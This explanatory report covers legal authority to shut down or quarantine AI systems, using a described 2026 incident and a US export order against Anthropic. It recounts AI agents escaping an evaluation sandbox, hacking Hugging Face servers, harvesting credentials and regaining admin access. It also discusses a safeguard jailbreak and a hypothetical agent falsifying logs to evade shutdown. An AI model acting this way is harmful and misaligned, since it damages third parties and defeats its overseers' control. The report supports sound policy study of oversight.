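# Legal powers to quarantine or shut down AI systems: authority, due process, and the line between shutdown and seizure

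## What it means to stop an AI system

A legal power to shut down an AI system lets a government agency or court compel someone to stop running the system, cut it off from its users or other computers, or hand it over. Whether such an order works depends first on engineering, because officials have to know what the system consists of, where its copies are and who can access them.

The question became urgent in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that models in an internal evaluation had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards inside a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access. From 8 July the models reached the internet through a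 previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the sandbox with program packages, and looked there for the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own side and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. On 23 July two members of Congress proposed a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order such systems shut down, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

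### What there is to stop

A trained AI model is a set of files containing its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A computer has to run the weights, a process engineers call inference. Stopping a model means stopping inference on every machine running it. Anyone who still has a copy of the weights and enough computing power can restart the model.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. According to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), this matters for enforcement because the sites that could run a system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than the sites that could have produced it.

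Control over copies depends on how the developer releases the model. Users reach a hosted model through an app or a programming interface, while the weights stay with the provider, who can refuse further requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, call such a release irreversible. Platforms like GitHub and Hugging Face can take down the copies they host, which deters many casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy saved or posted elsewhere. Some models fall between these two cases because the developer licenses closed weights to customers who run them on their own machines. Theft could also put closed weights beyond the developer's control, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

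Stopping an AI agent is more complicated, because an agent pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. To act on other computers, it needs credentials, which are passwords, tokens or keys that those computers accept as proof of identity. Halting inference stops the agent from taking new steps, but its credentials and any software it has installed still work. At Hugging Face, one agent planted a script that checked for new commands every five seconds. Switching off the model would have stopped that model from sending commands but left the script in place.

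OpenAI had the same problem on its own network. It found that on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model recovered key material that earlier agents had left in a software cache, and used it to give themselves administrator access again. Stopping the first model would not have prevented this, because someone still had to find and replace the leftover keys.

### Who can physically act

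Six parties can interrupt a running system, and they differ in how precisely they can do it.

The **developer** can stop inference on its own servers, close accounts and lock away the weights. The **business customer**, often called the deployer, can halt the agents it operates and revoke the credentials it gave them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a commercial tool for this from Salesforce's MuleSoft that halts a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account and then blocks the agent's credentials. The claim that it works against an evasive agent comes from the vendor itself.

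A **cloud provider** rents out computing power and can cut off the customer running the model. A **data centre operator** controls the building and can shut down the machines in it, including those owned by colocation customers, who rent space for their own hardware. **Network carriers** can cut the building's internet links, and the **electricity utility** can cut its grid supply. Interventions further from the model tend to disrupt more unrelated customers, because a building or a power line usually serves many of them.

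Sometimes an order to stop an AI system should go to someone other than the developer, the obvious recipient. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its technology, and no "kill switch" for it, once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic was contesting its designation as a supply chain risk, and the statement helped its case. If the statement is accurate, only the Pentagon can stop the copies it has deployed.

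The owner of a system under attack also has some power. Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's models, but it shut them out of its machines and replaced stolen credentials before OpenAI knew what had happened.

### The measures, from throttling to seizure

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), which proposes a graded set of restrictions for developers, uses “shutdown” for four different acts: pulling a model from the market, powering off the machines, decommissioning the model (which may include destroying its data or hardware) and barring redeployment until an independent review approves it. A company can recover from some of these within hours, but not from the destruction of every copy of a model.

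The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill introduced after the Hugging Face disclosure, adopts the phrase “deployment corrections” and lists throttling, disabling a capability, suspending and shutting down as separate steps, along with falling back to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The bill does not define “suspend” or “shut down”, but it requires a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights, so a shutdown under the bill could not mean deletion.

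The definitions below keep the terms apart. “Holder” means whoever had the weights before the measure.

| Measure | What stops | Who has the weights afterwards | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Part of the volume: fewer requests, fewer users or less computing power | The holder | Yes, at once |
| Disabling one capability | A single function, such as web browsing | The holder | Yes, if the holder keeps the original version |
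| Suspending accounts | Use by particular customers | The holder | Yes |
| Suspension | All use, for a time | The holder, with the system intact | Yes, by design |
| Quarantine | Contact with users, networks or other machines; the system may still run in isolation | The holder, usually under tighter access | Yes |
| Recall | Use by people who already have the model or product | The developer, plus anyone who kept a copy | Yes, but a recall of open weights is never complete |
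| Shutdown | All running of the system, with no set date for return | The holder | Yes, while the weights survive |
| Decommissioning | The service, permanently | The developer, unless it also deletes them | Only if the weights survive |
| Deletion | Any future run from the destroyed copies | Nobody, if every copy is gone | No, short of training again |
| Seizure | The owner's control; the system itself may keep running | The public authority, if the weights are what it takes | Yes, by return, though the authority may have made copies |

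Seizure differs from the other measures because it changes who controls the property and may leave the system running. An agency could seize a server and keep using the model, or order a model shut down without taking possession of anything.

Retiring a model is different from deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 under that policy on 5 January 2026, as it explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company withdrew the model from regular service but could bring it back.

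Ending user access is also different from ending inference. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used, so an order to withdraw it from the public would have had no effect.

OpenAI's handling of that model shows that a single stop can involve many of these measures. According to OpenAI, early on 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories that agents had been using as a message board. The company blocked the ExploitGym evaluation from running and at first denied all outbound network access to work in that research environment, which amounts to a quarantine. By 23 July staff reported that every workload using that family of models had been shut down and the weights locked. On 25 July the company halted all training and inference connected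 with the prototype and with models derived from it. It also moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as “quarantining” the weights. Nothing in either account suggests that OpenAI destroyed them.

Even so, on 29 July, ten days after the alert, the company found one more version from the same family, carrying little traffic, and shut it down. It took this long even though the company owned the model and had good reason to hurry. An outside authority that orders a developer to stop "the model" should expect a similar search, and probably a slower one if the copies belong to several companies.

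### The escalation ladder

Colgan and colleagues sort the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system into six levels, from the most precise to the bluntest. Their analysis covers only the United States.

1. **Detection and monitoring**, by the developer or deployer. This fails if the system conceals its activity or if nobody is watching closely enough.
2. **Voluntary network disconnection and revocation of credentials**, by the developer or cloud provider. The agent may hold credentials or accounts that no human knows about.
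3. **Model-level shutdown**, by the developer. Copies may already be running on machines the developer does not control.
4. **Facility-level shutdown**, by the data centre operator. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order could overcome a refusal, but it would take time.
5. **Compelled network disconnection**, by carriers, internet exchanges and colocation operators. Many private companies own the paths in and out, one missed path is enough to defeat the effort, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested.
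6. **Disconnection from the electricity grid**, by the utility, grid operator or government. Backup generators or batteries may keep the site running, as on-site power did at data centres in two recent events, or the agent may be using computers abroad.

The Hugging Face incident illustrates the first two rungs. Agents collected credentials that OpenAI did not know they had. Monitoring also failed, though not because the agents concealed their activity. An internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

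The evidence for the higher rungs is thinner, and Colgan and colleagues rely on a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses closed weights, adapts them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation centre. The developer has no operational control over the agent, so the third rung is unavailable. The agent creates new credentials for itself under the firm's billing account, and nobody has a full list of them to revoke. It also feeds the firm falsified logs. The scenario does not require superhuman capabilities, and its licensing arrangement resembles the one Anthropic described to the appeals court.

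The paper gives four reasons why a response might escalate to cutting power at the grid: the developer will not act, the developer cannot act, the agent has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or the people in charge cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. These are not necessarily independent, since a capable system could bring about all four by deceiving or coercing the people responsible. The paper also acknowledges that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up on new machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

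People are likely to disagree about whether control has been lost, because experts define loss of control differently. Colgan and colleagues use a definition from the research organisation RAND, in which loss of control occurs when human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Bengio and colleagues' glossary has a stricter definition, which requires that the system operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The July intrusion arguably meets RAND's definition, but it does not meet the stricter one because OpenAI regained control.

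### A company's choice and a legal order

Everything OpenAI did in July was its own decision. Microsoft had earlier withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien, Ee and Williams cite both cases to show that voluntary shutdown is not unusual, but they doubt that it will stay easy. Hardly anyone depended on Tay or Galactica, whereas suddenly stopping a widely used model would break customers' products and send some customers to competitors. They therefore suggest that regulation or financial incentives may have to support a company's decision to shut down a model.

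A voluntary stop also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. OpenAI took its compromised package software offline on 5 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The company has since tightened its rules, though it can revise them when it chooses. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. OpenAI also paused a form of training on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, but it can lift these pauses too.

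A legal order takes that choice away. The company must comply even if it thinks the danger is overstated, it risks penalties if it refuses, and it cannot restart until the authority or a court allows it. Such a power will appeal to anyone who thinks the July restart came too soon. But the July events also give some reason for caution, because an official deciding on 5 July would have relied on OpenAI's engineers, and the leaders handling the incident had not yet grasped what the agents' message board meant. The US government had already intervened once, in June, when the Commerce Department issued export controls that, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026), temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic.

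## Legal authority, tested on the June 2026 order against Anthropic

An official may order someone to stop running an AI system only if a law grants the power to do so. Correctly judging that the system is dangerous does not create that power. The law must cover both the thing the official wants to control and the conduct the official wants to stop, and the official must make the findings and follow the steps the law requires.

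The Commerce Department's June 2026 export controls on Anthropic are the first known US order to take a deployed commercial model offline, which makes them the best available test of this principle. Washington had restricted exports of AI hardware before, but it had never used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic complied, and a customer's lawsuit ended before any judge ruled on the order, so its legality is still unsettled.

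### From launch to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners received it, for defensive cybersecurity work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the finding. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove the safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

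Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the events of Friday 12 June. Officials spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, but failed. At 1 pm Eastern time, according to a source at the company, the government called and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further detail. The models stayed up. At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

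The call and the letter had different legal weight. The call, as Axios describes it, was a demand made without citing a statute. In the letter, Lutnick cited export control law and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

Even so, Lutnick did not order a shutdown. He required Anthropic to get an individual licence before it exported, re-exported or transferred either model. The requirement covered access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. American users could have kept access to both models, but the requirement took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models kept running.

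The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic flew a senior technical team to Washington over the weekend. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models.

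Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out the different terms on which the two models returned. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks risky ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Mythos 5 came back for vetted US institutions, which Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* numbers at roughly 100, while Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government on wider access. By then neither model needed an export licence, but Mythos 5 remained restricted because of Anthropic's own limited-release policy and its understanding with officials.

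Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government testing. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. But an executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for sharing models before release, and Anthropic made these promises after more than two weeks of negotiating under an export control.

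### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model to do something its safeguards should block. They disagree about how serious it was and how Anthropic reacted.

White House adviser David Sacks gave the administration's account the day after the order, Tom's Hardware reported. He said a trusted partner of both sides had broken the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then issued the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. Another official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and distributed the model anyway.

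Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night as the order, described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

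Two weeks later Anthropic published test results showing that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Meanwhile, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

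These results weaken the claim that the jailbreak exposed something uniquely dangerous, although they come from the company with the most to gain from them. The government has not published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that, according to Kessler, the evaluation took place at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested both its old and its new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

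The accounts of the refusal may conflict less than they seem to. According to Fortune (2026), citing Politico, Amodei argued in the calls that the bypass was narrow. An official who thought it was serious could easily have heard that as a refusal to fix it. The accounts of the launch are harder to reconcile. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release, but an official said the administration had tried to delay it, as Lawfare noted in a piece critical of the company.

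A third explanation, reported in the press, was that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that this account had a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. This explanation would have fit the order's legal basis better than the jailbreak did, because the rule Lutnick cited concerns foreign military intelligence.

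### The statute and the two grounds in the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It covers "items", meaning commodities, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the 12 June letter, one from the Act and one from the regulations.

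The first is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Congress attached an interagency and public notice process to this power in § 4817(b)(2). On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process before it treated the two models as an emerging technology and, if not, what basis it claimed for bypassing it. They sent twelve questions in all and requested a reply by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

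The order went through no interagency review. Kessler testified that it needed none, because the department does not necessarily use the same interagency process for "is informed" letters as for licences. This explains the form of the order, but not how the department could also rely on § 4817 without taking the steps that the House members had pointed to in that section.

An "is informed" letter is a notice from BIS telling one company that it needs a licence for a stated kind of export, even if the published rules would not otherwise require one. It takes effect on receipt, and BIS need not first publish a draft rule for comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip and chip-equipment makers, usually about sales to particular customers in China. The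 letters stay confidential and often come before broader public restrictions. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was to remain in force until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

The authority for this letter came from the second ground, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), which lets BIS impose a licence requirement when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or a "military-intelligence end user" in certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the finding had some factual support, since the public record described a model with strong offensive cyber abilities. The reach of the order is harder to justify. BIS used a rule about the intelligence services of a short list of countries to ban access for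 nearly every non-American, whatever their country or purpose, and the lawyers found no precedent for that.

The government could reply that if Anthropic cannot tell a French student from a Russian intelligence officer using a French account, a narrower order might let the officer through. This is a reasonable argument for a broad precaution, but it does not appear in the letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

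### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Both grounds require an export, a re-export or a transfer. Fable 5 is a hosted model, so its weights stay on servers under Anthropic's control. To cover users abroad, the government has to show that the model itself left the country. To cover foreign nationals inside the United States, it needs the "deemed export" rule in § 734.13(b).

Under that rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A US company that shows controlled chip designs to an Iranian engineer in California has, for legal purposes, exported them to Iran. The rule doesn't cover releases to American citizens or lawful permanent residents. Whether it applies to Anthropic depends on the meaning of "release" and on what the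 government says Anthropic released.

**The weights** are the easiest case, because handing them over looks much like handing over any other controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export law. But a control on the weights alone would have affected only Anthropic employees who handle them and are neither citizens nor permanent residents, not ordinary users. Rozenshtein notes that some of those employees might have been the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

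The regulations had contained an entry for certain model weights, 4E091, since January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In June 2026 Lutnick did not rely on that entry but named the models themselves as the controlled item, which Mayer Brown's lawyers believe the department had never done before. They also think the reasoning has a gap, because information counts as "technology" only if it is necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter identified no such item. The regulatory definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from at least 1996 and had nothing to do with AI.

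**The outputs** give the government a stronger argument. If Fable 5 writes instructions that someone needs in order to build or use a controlled cyber weapon, the instructions may themselves be "technology". The user receives them, so there is no difficulty over "release". Rozenshtein thinks this reading arguably works. But it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and most of what users ask of Fable 5 has nothing to do with weapons. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government has to argue that Anthropic's filters cannot reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal question therefore depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

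The Harvard Law Review essay raises two objections to the outputs theory. First, Lutnick's letter covered the models and did not mention outputs or any controlled item they might help someone build. Second, an answer the model has not yet written is at most something a user could potentially obtain, which BIS itself does not consider a release.

Only the **mere access** theory could support the whole order, because only a control on access covers every foreign user and every prompt. It is also the weakest of the three theories. The essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access does not count as one because it reveals nothing of the underlying technology. Someone chatting with Fable 5 does not see its weights, architecture or source code.

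BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that a customer who uses software or computing power remotely, without receiving technology or source code, has not received an export. Industry has relied on those opinions ever since, and they were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent the letter.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If outsiders can extract much of a model's ability through ordinary use, then access does give away some of the technology. The essay answers with an analogy. Programmers write source code, which a machine converts into object code that computers can run but people can hardly read. A skilled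 engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule excludes object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat session a release.

The analogy has limits. Distillation may now be cheaper and more rewarding than reverse engineering ever was, and the regulators who excluded object code were not thinking about models that improve by copying other models. These differences are an argument for a new rule, but they do not change what the existing rule covers.

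Rozenshtein's overall verdict, that the legal framework was "facially plausible", is narrower than it may sound. It appeared on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to infer which powers the department was using. He was also comparing the order with the Pentagon's earlier designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which he considered legally dubious. And he doubted that the framework covered access, writing that it is "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. The essayist at Harvard, who had seen the letter, found its legal backing "novel and uncertain". The two disagree more about how much weight to give the parts of the law that fit the order than about the law itself.

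The Treasury can also restrict dealings with foreigners under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But the Act bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Export law also has an exception for software that its maker has already distributed widely. The essay treats this as a plausible defence for Anthropic, although the company had widely distributed access to Fable 5 rather than its files.

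On 12 January 2026 the House had already passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS may regulate. Its House sponsor, Mike Lawler, told colleagues that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items", according to Capitol Releases. The senators behind the companion bill were more careful, saying that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address" the subject (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025).

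A court would not treat such statements as proof of what an earlier Congress meant, and legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already has. Still, BIS itself had lobbied for the bill, which is awkward for the government. The bill had not become law by mid-November. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three export bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* names the three, and this bill is not among them.

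### The lawsuit that ended early, and the rule that followed

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion is American, but its developers included Canadians working from Canada, and its product depended on Fable 5. In *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States*, the company asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company that falls behind during a suspension may never catch up.

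Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials. A judge would have had to decide whether access is an export. But Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and Legion dropped the case once it regained access, as its lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

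The same thing could easily happen again. A 19-day suspension does its damage long before a court reaches the merits, and the government can end the case by lifting the suspension. The developer has the strongest claim but also the most reason to negotiate. When The Next Web asked about Legion's suit, Anthropic responded with a statement thanking the administration for its partnership.

Officials treat the power as established. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward with its models before release. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay outside the voluntary process. An untested reading of the law can be an effective threat because a developer must weigh criminal penalties against the chance of winning in court months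 later.

In November 2026 BIS published a rule on remote access, but it concerns chips and servers and does not settle the question about models. Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing power to companies based in, or owned from, China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The rule does not apply to a bank in Toronto that sends prompts to Fable 5.

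Two parts of the rule are relevant to the June order. First, BIS has moved away from its old position that selling computing power over a network falls outside export law, and it did so without the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has statutory authority for all of this. If courts accept the rule, the government's argument about hosted models will be easier to make, though it would still have to show that a model is a controlled item. Second, the rule adds another "is informed" provision, for exports of specified items to certain persons or destinations.

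Second, BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091 for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The regulations therefore no longer contain an entry written for weights, the part of a model that fits export law best. Mayer Brown's lawyers had suggested in June that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the main control list, to publish technical criteria that would apply to every developer.

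## Powers to stop AI systems that already exist

Officials could use several laws besides export control against an AI system already in operation. Legislators wrote most of them to govern other things, such as factory output, foreign money, unsafe goods or personal data, so each covers only part of an AI service. The European Union's AI Act is the main exception, though some of its provisions do not yet apply.

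### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president direct private industry for national defence, a term Congress has widened to cover many kinds of emergency. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of what the federal government could do about advanced AI without new legislation, ranks the Act first among eleven possible sources of authority.

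Title I comes closest to a power to stop a model. It lets the president put government contracts ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities. Neither power explicitly covers halting a product, so officials would have to do so indirectly. The institute suggests that they could reserve scarce chips for companies that meet licensing conditions, or order a company that fails to meet them to put other work first. In theory, they could also place a priority order for so much of a cloud provider's capacity that the provider had no machines left for a model running there.

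The institute considers such aggressive uses unlikely. No administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used priority orders to get more masks and ventilators made. When the Biden administration relied on the Act to make AI developers report on their models, critics objected that the statute is about production, not restriction. The institute found this objection legally dubious, but the Biden measure only collected information, and the objection would be stronger against an order to stop work.

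That reporting duty was the Act's first significant use for AI. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most capable models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, who held the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, but it wanted to make the company supply Claude on the military's terms.

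The Act no longer lets the president take property such as a model's weights. Congress let its requisition power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

The rest of the Act may soon lapse as well. It has always had an expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and Congress let it lapse as recently as October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, although the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* argues that they may still place orders under some existing contracts. A stopgap spending law that Trump signed in early September 2026 extended the defence production authorities, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The Senate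 Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. A separate bill would extend the Act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Section 708 would survive a lapse. It lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. The institute notes that rival developers could use it to agree on a pause. This could help in an emergency involving several companies, but any of them could decline to join.

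### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the government block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The government could use this power, for example, to stop an American cloud company from doing business with a Chinese AI developer.

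The Act is poorly suited to domestic accidents. The models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an American company's test, so officials would have struggled to show that the threat came from abroad.

Even when the threat is foreign, the Act does not let the president directly or indirectly regulate or prohibit the import or export of "informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. A model's written answers look much like the items on that list. The weights are harder to classify because they can be published as a file, but people use them to run software rather than read them.

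The closest precedent is the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok under the Act in 2020. Two federal judges blocked the restrictions, partly because the app's users were exchanging informational materials. Congress passed a separate law on TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. An AI company could likewise argue that its chatbot's users are exchanging informational materials. The government could reply that TikTok carried videos that people had made, whereas a model generates new text on request and may also take actions.

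The US government has so far applied the Act to investment and computing power in the AI industry, but not in ways that would stop a running model. An August 2023 order restricted American investment in Chinese AI companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who train large models.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

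The executive order on advanced AI that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 does not appear to give the government power to stop a model. Its arrangement for sharing models before release is voluntary. When Kessler warned companies in July about not joining the arrangement, he pointed to export controls rather than the order.

The order could not have gone much further by itself. A president can tell agencies how to use the powers Congress has given them. But the Supreme Court held in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. An order creating a new power to switch off private AI systems would face the same objection.

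### Consumer protection, recalls and injunctions

American regulators have stopped some specialised AI systems under consumer protection and road safety laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction or use its own, slower administrative procedure.

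In December 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security in its shops. The FTC had alleged that the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The settlement bound only Rite Aid, so other retailers could keep using similar software.

Recall powers work best when the AI is part of a physical product. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars after the federal road safety regulator raised concerns that its Full Self-Driving Beta software could behave unsafely at junctions. Tesla sent corrected software over the air, so owners did not have to return their cars. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of other hazardous goods after a hearing, but its statute covers "articles" for consumers, and a hosted model may not count as one. The agency would have a stronger case against a talking toy that runs on such a model,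 but recalling the toy would leave the model running on its server.

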